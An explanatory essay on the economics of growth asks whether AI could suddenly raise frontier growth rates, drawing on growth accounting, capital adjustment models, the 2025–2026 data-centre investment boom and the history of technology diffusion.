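# Why economic growth rates change slowly, and whether AI could make them jump

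## Growth rates, levels and what would count as a sudden break

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services a country produces. Economists usually measure this output by gross domestic product (GDP), corrected for inflation. GDP divided by population is output per person, a rough measure of average living standards. The level of output is the amount a country produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. Much of the theory concerns frontier economies, which already use the best available technology and so cannot grow by copying richer countries. Economists usually treat the United States as the frontier for the past century or so.

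American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), the Stanford economist Charles Jones traces its rise from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, at constant prices, a nearly 17-fold increase. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. Jones nevertheless thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, as he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Whether it could do so suddenly depends on how steady the growth rate has really been, and why.

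### Growth accounting

Growth accounting, which Robert Solow made famous in 1957, splits the growth of output among its sources. It starts from a production function, a formula linking output *Y* to capital *K* (machines, buildings, equipment) and hours of labour *L*:

Y = A Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

The exponent α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. For small changes the formula becomes a sum:

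growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose that output and capital each grow by 3 percent in a year, hours grow by 1 percent, and the capital share is 0.3. Capital then contributes 0.9 percentage points and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.4 points for TFP. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises by 2 percent. TFP accounts for 1.4 points of that rise, and the increase in capital per hour worked accounts for the other 0.6.

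Some of that extra capital exists only because productivity rose, since firms that can produce more also invest more. Jones therefore rearranges the formula so that capital counts as a source of growth only when it grows faster than output. In the example, the ratio of capital to output is unchanged, so the formula attributes the whole 2 percent to productivity (1.4 divided by the labour share, 0.7). An economy is on a balanced growth path when output, capital and knowledge each grow at a constant rate, and the American economy has looked fairly close to this.

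Jones's figures for the US private business sector are in percent a year and use the rearranged formula. "Labour composition" covers changes in the workforce such as rising education.

| Period | TFP | Capital–output ratio | Labour composition | Output per hour (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 1990–1995 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
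| 1995–2000 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1948–2013 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

TFP accounts for 80 percent of growth over the whole period and nearly all of the variation between periods. This is slightly uncomfortable because TFP is a residual, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance". New knowledge raises it, but so does anything else that lets the same inputs produce more, such as a better allocation of workers among firms.

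### How steady the American trend is

Booms and recessions can distort estimates of trend growth. A growth rate measured from a boom year to a slump year is too low, and the reverse is too high. Jones therefore measures from one cyclical peak to another. By this measure, output per person grew by 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was passing its previous peak.

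Growth rates vary much more when measured by calendar decade. *U.S. Economic Growth*, a course handout of official data, lists growth per person at 2.96 percent a year for 1961–70 and only 0.82 percent for 2001–10, which included the financial crisis. The average for 1947–2025 is 1.96 percent.

Productivity growth changed sharply twice in the postwar period. After 1973, growth in output per hour fell by half, and slower TFP growth accounted for all of the decline. Economists still disagree about the cause. In the late 1990s, as information technology spread, growth in output per hour almost doubled, from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. The faster growth lasted about a decade. Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated that trend productivity growth then returned to near its 1973–1995 pace. Growth in output per person changed less in both episodes. It slowed from 2.50 percent before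 1973 to 1.82 percent after, then averaged 2.13 percent from 1995 to 2007.

Such changes could be breaks in the trend or ordinary noise, and anyone who picks a date after looking at the chart will tend to find a break there. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) reviewed tests for breaks whose dates are unknown. In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001) applied one such test to 16 industrial countries, using data that for most of them ran from 1870 or earlier to 1989. They fitted a trend line whose height and slope could both change at two dates, and tried every possible pair of dates. They kept the pair that gave the strongest evidence against a "unit root", the rival hypothesis that output has no fixed trend to return to and every shock shifts it permanently. They then compared the result with 5,000 simulated series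 that contained no breaks.

For US output per person, the test identified breaks in 1929 and 1955. Growth averaged 1.77, 2.13 and 1.85 percent in the three periods, so the last rate was only 5 percent higher than the first. In the average country, growth rose from 1.32 to 2.39 percent. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that it is risky to base theories of growth on American experience alone. Their concern is reasonable, because the US record is both the steadiest in the sample and the one economists quote most. But much of the variation elsewhere came from war. Japan grew by 7.7 percent a year between its breaks in 1944 and 1973, after a collapse in output. Across the sample, countries whose output fell further tended to grow faster afterwards. Britain's rise from 1.13 to 2.13 percent after 1945 is harder to attribute to war, but by then Britain was no longer the frontier economy.

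The break dates are less reliable than their precision suggests. For total US output, every version of the test puts one break in 1929. The other falls in 1955 if the trend line's slope may change at both dates, in 1942 if the slope may change at only one, and in 1978 if only the line's height may change. Ben-David and colleagues also acknowledge that a finite series cannot distinguish a new permanent growth rate from a very long transition back to the old one.

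### Constant percentages or constant amounts

All of this assumes that growth is naturally measured in percentages. Textbook models have TFP growing exponentially, so that each year's gain is a fixed percentage of the current level. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that TFP instead rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45 percent growth at the start, but about 1.2 percent after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1 percent after 60. If this is right, the post-1973 slowdown needs no special cause, because a fixed gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising level. Living standards would keep rising, since investment responds to higher TFP and output per hour still increases by ever larger amounts, but the growth rate of output per hour would drift towards zero.

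Philippon illustrated the difference by imagining two forecasters in 1983, each with data going back to 1947. A forecaster who extended a straight line would have come close to actual TFP up to 2019, while one who assumed a constant percentage growth rate would have overshot badly. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) then formally tested the two models in *Is Growth Additive?*, using US data from 1890 to 2022 (this is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones). They gave the exponential model a prior probability of 90 percent and updated it according to how well each model predicted TFP ten years ahead. By the end of the sample, the additive model had almost all the probability, and its mean squared forecast error was less than half that of the exponential model. Allowing both models two breaks did not change the result. The additive model also had smaller forecast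 errors in 22 of the 23 countries compared.

The case for the additive model is strong for the decades since the Second World War but much weaker for earlier periods, and the comparison with the rival model is inconclusive up to 1960. The additive model also needs breaks, which Philippon puts in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. Straight lines therefore describe the periods between accelerations rather well but don't explain the accelerations. In the NBER version of their 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues limit their main claim to the United States and call TFP growth there "conditionally additive".

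The break around 1930 looks much larger in absolute terms than in percentage terms. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, the estimated yearly increase more than tripled, from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. In the same data, trend growth rose from about 1.5 to about 2 percent.

### How smoothing can hide a break

Economists can't observe trend growth directly, so they estimate it by averaging over noisy years, which blurs sudden breaks. One of Philippon's estimates, for example, gives a weight of 5 percent to the latest year and 95 percent to the previous estimate. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 2 to 4 percent and stays there. After five years this estimate has reached only 2.45 percent, and it does not pass 3 percent until the fourteenth year. Doubling the weight on the latest year would move that to the seventh year but produce more false alarms.

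Other methods can also obscure sudden breaks. A moving average centred on each year makes a sudden change look like a gradual one that began earlier. Jones and colleagues allowed for breaks in trend growth but required each regime to last at least 20 years, so a burst as short as that of 1995–2005 could not have been identified as a separate regime, however large it was. They also cite earlier work showing that the productivity shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were hard to detect as they happened.

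Some of the smoothness in published trends is therefore an artefact, but not all of it can be, because the level of output can be checked without any smoothing. If American growth had doubled from 2 to 4 percent for 15 years, output per person would have ended up about a third above its old path. Income per person has instead stayed close to a single 2 percent line over the long record, so there was no lasting doubling, although short bursts may have gone unnoticed.

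### Levels, rates and two thresholds

Claims about AI are often about levels ("twice as rich by 2040"), and it helps to convert them into growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years expects growth of 4.7 percent a year, since 2 to the power 1/15 is 1.047. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years would require growth of 16.6 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years |
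|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

A technology can also raise the level of output once without changing the long-run growth rate. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19 percent higher. The faster that gain arrives, the more it raises growth in the meantime. If it arrived evenly over 20 years on top of 2 percent growth, the rate would be about 2.9 percent during that period. Over ten years it would be 3.8 percent, and over five years 5.6 percent. In each case growth then returns to 2 percent, although people stay richer than they would have been.

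A sudden break here means at least a doubling of a frontier economy's trend growth rate within about five years. For American output per person, that would be a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent or more. The baseline matters because the handout's figures put growth per person at only 1.21 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, and doubling that would merely bring back the pace of the 1950s and 1960s. Using the trend rate excludes rebounds from recession and one-time gains in the level of output that are complete within a few years. The late 1990s don't meet this standard because, although growth in output per hour came close to doubling, growth in output per person did not, and the burst faded.

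The restriction to frontier economies is needed because growth elsewhere is far more variable. A country that can borrow techniques from abroad may see its growth rate change within a few years, as China did around 1980, when its total factor productivity went from stagnating to rising rapidly.

Explosive growth is much more extreme. In the literature on AI, it means total output, rather than output per person, growing at about ten times the usual rate, with the threshold often set at 30 percent a year. US GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1947 to 2025. Growth between 4 and 30 percent a year would be unprecedented at the frontier but still not explosive. An economy that became ten times as rich in 15 years would fall within this range.

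### Three kinds of explanation

Economists give three broad kinds of reasons for steady growth. One kind concerns stocks that change slowly. Capital, skills and knowledge have built up over decades, so even a large rise in what a country adds each year is small compared with what it already has. American capital of all types, for instance, is worth about three years of GDP, so extra investment equal to 3 percent of GDP increases the capital stock by only 1 percent.

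Growth rates may also change slowly because improvements arrive gradually. An invention raises output only as firms adopt it, reorganise work around it and train people to use it, and as laws and institutions adjust. A large gain in the level of output then shows up as a small addition to growth over many years, like the 19 percent gain spread over two decades.

In the remaining explanations, slow parts of production hold back fast ones. Jones observes that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but that we are not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to compute, and the rest of production has not sped up to match.

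If growth rates change slowly because capital and knowledge take time to build up, AI would have to bring about investment or research on a far larger scale to make growth jump. If the reason is that new technology arrives gradually, adoption would have to be faster. If slow tasks hold back the rest of the economy, neither change would be enough, and AI would have to take over those tasks or speed them up.

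## How fast the stock of machines and buildings can grow

The standard account of how a country builds up capital is a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In the model, a country invests a fixed share *s* of its output every year, while a fixed fraction δ of its existing machines and buildings wears out. The capital stock therefore grows at this rate:

growth of K = s × Y/K − δ

As in growth accounting, output comes from capital and labour, with a capital share of α. The labour force grows at rate *n*, and in the long run better technology raises output per worker at rate *g*. Common textbook values are 1 percent for *n*, 2 percent for *g*, 5 percent for the depreciation rate δ and one third for α.

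With these values, output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year on the balanced growth path. Investment must equal 8 percent of the capital stock each year. Of that, 5 points replace capital that wears out and 3 points add to the stock. A country that invests 20 percent of its output can do this if its capital is worth 2.5 years of output. In the United States, capital is worth closer to three years of output.

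### The speed of adjustment

Suppose a country's capital is 1 percent below its balanced path. Output is then only a third of a percent below, because the capital share is one third, so each unit of capital yields two thirds of a percent more output than usual. Investment, normally 8 percent of the capital stock, rises in the same proportion, to 8.053 percent. Capital now grows 0.053 points faster than its path, which closes 5.3 percent of the gap in a year. Groth (2010), in *Speed of adjustment and other issues*, derives the general formula:

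speed of adjustment = (1 − α)(n + g + δ)

At 5.3 percent a year, half the gap closes in 13 years. If the capital share is two thirds, the speed falls to 2.7 percent and closing half the gap takes 26 years. The investment share *s* does not appear in the formula, so a country that invests more is heading for a higher level of output but takes just as long to get halfway there.

This makes it hard to speed up growth through investment alone. To double growth in output per person from 2 to 4 percent, capital would have to grow by 9 percent a year instead of 3, because each extra point of capital growth adds only a third of a point to output growth. Investment would have to rise from 20 to 35 percent of output, and consumption would fall by almost a fifth. Even at that rate of investment, growth in output per person would slow as capital became more plentiful relative to labour, to 3.3 percent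 after five years and 2.9 percent after ten. It would eventually return to 2 percent, though people would remain richer than they would have been without the extra investment.

A sudden gain in productivity also takes time to have its full effect. If AI raised TFP by 10 percent overnight, output would rise by 10 percent at once. The higher output would pay for more investment, which would eventually add another 5 percent. Half of that further gain would come in the first 13 years or so, and at its fastest, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

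Economists have estimated the speed of adjustment by comparing countries, after allowing for differences in the paths they are heading towards. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's textbook gives a speed of about 2 percent a year, which means closing half the gap takes 35 years. Groth calculates that a speed this slow requires a capital share of 0.75, which is much too high for machines and buildings, though perhaps reasonable if capital includes people's skills. In *Conditional Convergence Revisited*, McQuinn and Whelan instead estimate about 7 percent a year, or ten years to close half the gap. In *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross Country Growth Dynamics*, they attribute the slower estimates to a mistaken assumption about technology, not to a fault in Solow's model.

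West Germany's recovery after the Second World War falls between these estimates. Output per worker had dropped to less than a third of its pre-war level, and according to *Using the Solow Growth Model*, an online teaching text, the country closed half the gap to its old growth path within 12 years. But capital alone can hardly explain the recovery. With a capital share of one third, the country would have had to lose 96 percent of its capital stock for that loss alone to cut output by two thirds. Much of the recovery probably came from getting surviving factories and their suppliers working again.

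### Why capital cannot explain long periods of fast growth

*Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model* (King and Rebelo, 1989) turned this kind of arithmetic into a general objection. American output per person grew about sevenfold between 1870 and 1970. King and Rebelo asked what interest rates would have been if half of that increase had come from the economy catching up with its balanced growth path.

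In that case technology multiplied output by four, and catching up multiplied it by the remaining 1.75. With a capital share of one third, capital must have started at less than a fifth of its balanced level. Each unit of it would then have produced about three times as much as normal. King and Rebelo assumed a normal real interest rate of 6.5 percent and a depreciation rate of 10 percent, so capital normally earns 16.5 percent before depreciation. Three times that is about 50 percent, and subtracting depreciation leaves a real interest rate of about 40 percent at the start of the century.

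Nothing like this appears in the historical record, where real interest rates vary fairly little over long periods. The mismatch is worse for Japan, whose output per person rose from 19 percent of the American level in 1950 to 74 percent in 1980. If a shortage of capital had caused the whole gap in 1950, the Japanese interest rate that year would have been near 500 percent.

The objection also changes how long the adjustment should take. Solow assumed that people save the same share of income whatever the return. King and Rebelo let people save more when returns were high, and the economy in their model then closed half the gap in about six years. When they assumed people were very reluctant to postpone consumption, closing half the gap took 24 years, but the extreme interest rates lasted longer too. The 13-year figure therefore depends on how saving responds to returns. If AI made new capital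 unusually profitable, investment could respond faster, and the high returns would be visible while it did.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build this slower response into their model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They assume that the capital stock ends up 3 percent larger for every 1 percent rise in the rent on capital. In their middle scenario, by the start of 2030, AI does 12 percent of the work that people did in 2024. The rent on capital is then 4.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and wages are 1.9 percent higher. If the supply of capital had adjusted fully, its rent would not have risen and wages would be 5.5 percent higher. The strength of the assumed response is a judgement. They made it about half as strong as in the study they took the idea from, because much of the evidence suggests that capital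 responds less.

### Installation costs, building times and old equipment

Firms that expand quickly have to interrupt production, train staff and compete for scarce installers. These adjustment costs rise with the speed of expansion. The simple model leaves them out, so a dollar of investment immediately becomes a dollar of productive capital.

Economists look for evidence of installation costs in Tobin's q, the ratio of the stock-market value of a firm's capital to the cost of buying it new. If installation cost nothing, q would be close to 1, because investors would not pay more for an existing factory than for a new one. When installation is slow and expensive, a working factory is worth more than its parts cost, and q rises above 1.

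King and Rebelo used Lawrence Summers's 1981 estimates, which imply that q equals 1 when investment is 8.8 percent of the capital stock and rises by 0.32 for each extra percentage point. The investment boom described above, which raised investment from 8 to 14 percent of the capital stock, would push q to about 2.7, meaning the last dollar of equipment would cost about $2.70 by the time it was running.

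Adjustment costs this large would bring down the extreme interest rates but produce extreme share prices. In King and Rebelo's simulation, q averaged 3.2 over the first five years, while the highest value Summers reported for 1933–1978 was barely above 2. King and Rebelo also doubt that the costs are realistic, since at the start of the simulation each extra unit of capital costs another 3.4 units to install. Summers's numbers are therefore probably too high for a large expansion, but smaller costs of the same kind would still hold back a large acceleration more than a small one.

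Construction also takes time. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, followed American data-centre projects from 2003 to 2025. Developers abandoned about a third of all plans. The average project took 11 months from plan to ground-breaking and another 9 to completion. Projects worth more than $250 million took an average of 15 months and then another 20, or nearly three years in total. If growth is to double within five years, firms therefore have to start planning most of the additional large projects in the first two.

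Some improvements also reach production only through new equipment. A factory gains nothing from a better robot until it installs one. If old equipment wears out at 5 percent a year, half of it is still in use after about 14 years. If the total capital stock also grows by 3 percent a year, new equipment makes up half of it after about nine years. Firms can scrap old machines early, but they lose whatever those machines would still have earned.

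This delay matters less for AI that runs as software in a data centre, because people can use it through the computers and phones they already own. It applies fully to robots and self-driving lorries. Accounting for the delay still doesn't make the capital explanation of Japan's growth plausible, because when King and Rebelo assumed that technology arrived only in new equipment, the implied interest rate for 1950 was as high as before.

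### What full automation changes

Capital runs into diminishing returns because each additional machine has fewer workers to operate it. If machines could do all the work, this would stop. Doubling the number of machines would double output, and the capital share would be one. The speed of adjustment would then be zero because, as Groth shows, there would be no balanced level for capital to settle at. Output would simply grow as fast as capital:

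growth of Y = s × Y/K − δ

King and Rebelo noticed that a capital share of income close to one would allow long transitions at ordinary interest rates. They rejected that assumption because actual capital shares are far lower, but full automation would bring the share close to one.

| Investment (percent of output) | Capital (years of output) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 35 | 2.5 | 9% |
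| 50 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 87.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 30% |

In the top row, an economy that automated everything would still grow by 3 percent a year if it kept investing 20 percent of its output and capital stayed as expensive as before. But higher investment would now raise growth permanently, rather than temporarily as in the ordinary Solow economy. If it invested 35 percent of its output, it would grow by 9 percent every year.

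Investment would probably rise above 20 percent, because high returns would give people a strong reason to save. Owners of capital would receive all of the economy's income, so if capital were worth 2.5 years of output, they would earn 40 percent a year on it, or 35 percent after depreciation. How much more people would invest depends on how willing they are to postpone consumption. Differences in that willingness also explain why the adjustment took six years in one of King and Rebelo's simulations and 24 years in another.

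### Machines that build machines

The other way to reach 30 percent growth is to make capital cheaper relative to what it produces. At the old investment rate, machines and buildings would have to be worth about seven months of output (0.57 years) instead of 30 months.

Cheap artificial workers would not be enough to produce 30 percent growth. Existing capital, such as factories, offices, houses and power lines, is worth 2.5 years of output, and artificial workers would add to that. Suppose that wages are two thirds of output and that the equipment to replace a worker costs one year's wages. Capital would then be worth about 3.2 years of output, and growth at the old investment rate would fall to 1.3 percent. Even if artificial workers were free, growth would be only 3 percent. To reach 30 percent, each dollar of ordinary capital would have to produce more than four times as much.

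Part of that gain might come from running machines for longer hours. A machine that now runs 40 hours a week could in principle run all 168, a little over four times as long. But power stations and chip factories already run day and night, and longer operating hours don't apply to houses. Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. The rest of the gain would have to come from automating construction and manufacturing, which would need to make new buildings and equipment much cheaper.

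A more promising route is for one part of the economy to grow by reinvesting everything it makes. One version of King and Rebelo's simulations has separate industries for capital goods and consumer goods. For that version to produce reasonable interest rates, the capital share would have to be close to one only in the capital goods industry. So the important question may be whether machines can build machines, even if people still do other work, such as cutting hair and teaching children.

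If robot factories used all their output to build more robot factories, and their equipment were worth 2.5 years of that output, they would grow by 35 percent a year. Suppose they started at 1 percent of the economy while the rest grew by 3 percent a year. After about nine years they would be a tenth of the economy, and total growth would have passed 6 percent. After 17 years they would be half of the economy. Growth becomes explosive in this example, but the change takes a couple of decades. It would be faster if the factories started larger or had cheaper equipment.

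Building times matter more in an automated economy than in the ordinary Solow economy, because each generation of machines depends on the output of the one before. An automated economy that could grow by 30 percent a year with instant construction would grow by only 19 percent if its machines took two years to build and their owners paid at the start. The machines finished each year would have been paid for out of the smaller output of two years earlier.

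The example also assumes the factories make all their own inputs. Real factories buy chips, copper and electricity from suppliers, and demand alone would not enable those suppliers to expand by 35 percent a year. And if the rest of the economy still needed workers and had a capital share of one third, 30 percent more machines each year would add only about 10 percentage points to its growth.

### The data-centre boom of 2025–2026

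AI companies' spending on data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI models run, helps show how fast one kind of capital can grow. Official US statistics have no single entry for this spending, so Brandsaas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimate it by adding spending on data-centre buildings to whatever businesses spend on computers above the 2015–2022 trend.

By this measure, investment was running at about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024. From the projects known in September 2025, they estimated that it would reach $180 billion by the end of that year and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, a sixfold rise in 18 months. In 90 percent of their simulations, the 2026 figure fell between about $240 billion and $450 billion, depending mostly on whether a few very large projects went ahead. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *September 2026 Data Center Report*, also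 find a steep rise, counting $84.1 billion of data-centre construction starts from January to July 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

Investment in a favoured sector can grow very fast and still add little to a country's total capital. Investment of $370 billion a year is about 1.2 percent of American GDP, and it adds 0.4 percent a year to the country's capital stock, before depreciation. If capital receives a third of national income, that would raise output growth by little more than 0.1 percentage points. Servers last only a few years, so they have to earn more per dollar each year than buildings do. If they earned 30 percent a year, they would add nearer 0.4 points, but much of the investment would soon go to replacing old ones.

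The building work and purchases also count towards GDP directly, whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful. Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that this spending added 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025, or about 0.2 points after subtracting imports, since much of the equipment comes from abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) also finds that imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. In Brandsaas and colleagues' most pessimistic scenario for 2027, firms still invest at a rate of $357 billion a year, but the contribution to growth is negative because they had invested more the year before. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that businesses' use of AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far.

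Plans have grown faster than construction. Developers announced about $7 billion of new projects a year from 2019 to 2022, almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Planned projects rose by 203 percent between March and August 2026, while operating ones rose by 124 percent, according to the trade publication Construction Dive's comparison of two counts by the data firm Cleanview. The two counts may classify some projects differently, so the comparison is rough.

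The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due for completion in 2026 to slip into 2027 or later, according to *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026*, an article by the software vendor Archdesk. About 16 gigawatts was due that year (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction at the time of the analysis. Such delays would postpone the investment without necessarily reducing it.

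Electricity is one constraint. The construction-data firm ConstructConnect says further growth in data centres depends on favourable regulation and more investment in power and water supplies. It expects work to start on $27.8 billion of American power infrastructure in 2026, nearly 70 percent more than in a weak 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues also see signs of strain in the supply of land, labour and equipment. Guckes and Bell report that the cost of data centres per square foot is rising sharply, so some of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more capacity.

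The same problem affects memory chips, further up the supply chain. AI processors have become much cheaper for a given amount of computing, but they also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Soto and colleagues describe its supply as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and most of the high-bandwidth kind. Carollo and colleagues find that demand has exceeded production capacity and driven up memory prices. Higher prices for data-centre inputs and software together raised overall American inflation.

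These price rises work much like adjustment costs, except that the buyer pays a supplier instead of losing production at its own site. They also give suppliers a reason to expand, but new chip plants and power stations take time to build too. A fully automated economy would face the same delays unless its machines could build them quickly.

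## Why new technologies take years to spread

AI raises output only as people put it to use, however fast companies build data centres. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt at first, then many adopt within a fairly short time, and the last users follow slowly. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve, which has a starting date, a speed and a ceiling (the share of possible users who ever adopt).

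A common measure of how fast a technology spreads is the time adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, collect estimates from earlier research. Jovanovic and Lach found an average of 15 years across 21 innovations, and Grübler found that most of the 265 innovations he studied took 15 to 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while hybrid corn took 4 to 12, depending on the area.

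### Learning from others and waiting until it pays

One explanation for the S-shape is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a simple model of imitation on 12 important innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The logic is that of an epidemic. If *a* is the share of possible users who have adopted, then

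yearly rise in a = b × a × (1 − a)

where *b* measures how readily the technology passes from one user to the next. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users are left. With *b* at 0.3, adoption rises by 0.3 percentage points a year when 1 percent have adopted, by 7.5 points at the halfway mark and by 2.7 points when 90 percent have adopted. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 15 years, the average in Jovanovic and Lach's sample.

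The other explanation is that potential users differ, and each adopts the technology when it becomes profitable for them. If a machine costs $1,000 a year and saves $2 an acre, it is profitable only on farms larger than 500 acres. If its price falls to $600 a year, it becomes profitable on farms larger than 300 acres. When most farms are medium-sized and few are very large or very small, a steadily falling price also produces an S-shaped curve, even if every farmer knows about the machine from the start.

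The best-known evidence for this account concerns hybrid corn, seed that breeders produce by crossing genetically unlike plants. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted logistic curves to the seed's adoption in American states and farming districts, which let him summarize the differences between places by when adoption began, how fast it spread and the level at which it leveled off. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained all three largely by profit.

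By 1936, hybrids made up a tenth of the corn that farmers planted in parts of Iowa, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Part of the delay was due to supply. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the districts with the largest markets.

Farmers adopted hybrid corn fastest where they stood to gain the most, which was where yields were high and farms grew a lot of corn. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, so a farmer who harvested 60 bushels an acre gained 9 to 12 bushels, and one who harvested 20 gained only 3 or 4. Profit also explained why adoption levelled off lower in some areas. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but the share had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts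 of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were so poor that farmers often lost money on hybrids.

Both explanations predict the same shape, so we can't tell from the shape alone which is right. In practice they overlap a good deal. Griliches noted that farmers took time to overcome their doubts about the new seed, and argued that they would notice a large advantage sooner than a small one. Profit therefore speeds up learning as well as giving people a reason to adopt. The evidence on Mansfield's innovations doesn't support a purely epidemic explanation either. Stokey (2018), in a lecture on technology diffusion, finds that profitability and cost explain much of the difference in how fast those innovations spread.

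Even the hybrid corn story may overstate how much adoption depended on farmers gradually discovering a fixed advantage. In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch attributes the spread beyond the earliest users to the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936, and its later acceleration to better varieties. If so, hybrid corn was not yet worth buying for many of the farmers who waited. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve driven only by time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried making adoption depend directly on profitability.

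### Why farmers waited for the tractor

The farm tractor is a famous case of slow adoption. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million, but only by 1960. Most farmers didn't buy tractors until the 1940s and 1950s, even though tractors had cost about as much in the 1920s. Earlier researchers blamed a lack of credit, uncertainty or farms that were too small. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that in 1929 only half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have had a tractor owned one.

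Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether farmers might have been right to wait before adopting tractors. Their model has no obstacles to adoption. Farmers know everything about tractors, can rent one for as long as they like, and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers. Manuelli and Seshadri put in the actual prices, wages and interest rates for 1910–1960 and an estimate of how much better tractors had become. The model reproduced the slow start and later acceleration of tractor adoption fairly well.

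Wages largely explain why tractors spread when they did. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, so a tractor saves more money when workers are expensive. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then halved by 1934, which made horses more attractive. Wages doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread quickly.

Improvements in the tractor also helped, but an improving product can give people a reason to delay buying. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and loses 10 percent of its value to wear each year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If prices are stable, owning it for a year costs about $143 in today's money. If buyers expect an equally good machine to be 10 percent cheaper next year, the old one will lose more of its value, and the cost of owning it for the year rises to about $229. A buyer who would barely gain from owning the machine at stable prices does better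 to wait.

The tractor study shows that slow adoption is not in itself evidence that something is wrong. Farmers may still have faced obstacles, since the study's model takes wages and tractor quality as given, and a model with some obstacles might fit about as well. By the same reasoning, if AI lowered the wages of the people whose work it could do, using it would save less money and it would spread more slowly, as happened with tractors in the early 1930s. Rising wages would speed up its spread.

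### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, covering 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries. This adoption lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn infer when a technology first reached each country from how its use grew afterwards, measured for instance by the number of telephones or the tonnage of ships. In their model, a technology is a long series of versions. Each new version a country adopts makes the technology more productive, but the gain shrinks as the number of versions already in use rises. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then ever more slowly, even after allowing for rising incomes.

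In the equation they estimate, this bend comes from the logarithm of the number of years since adoption. The logarithm rises by 0.18 between the fifth and sixth years, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. So if a technology's growth in a country is still slowing sharply, the country must have adopted it recently. In a 2008 working version of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn used this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

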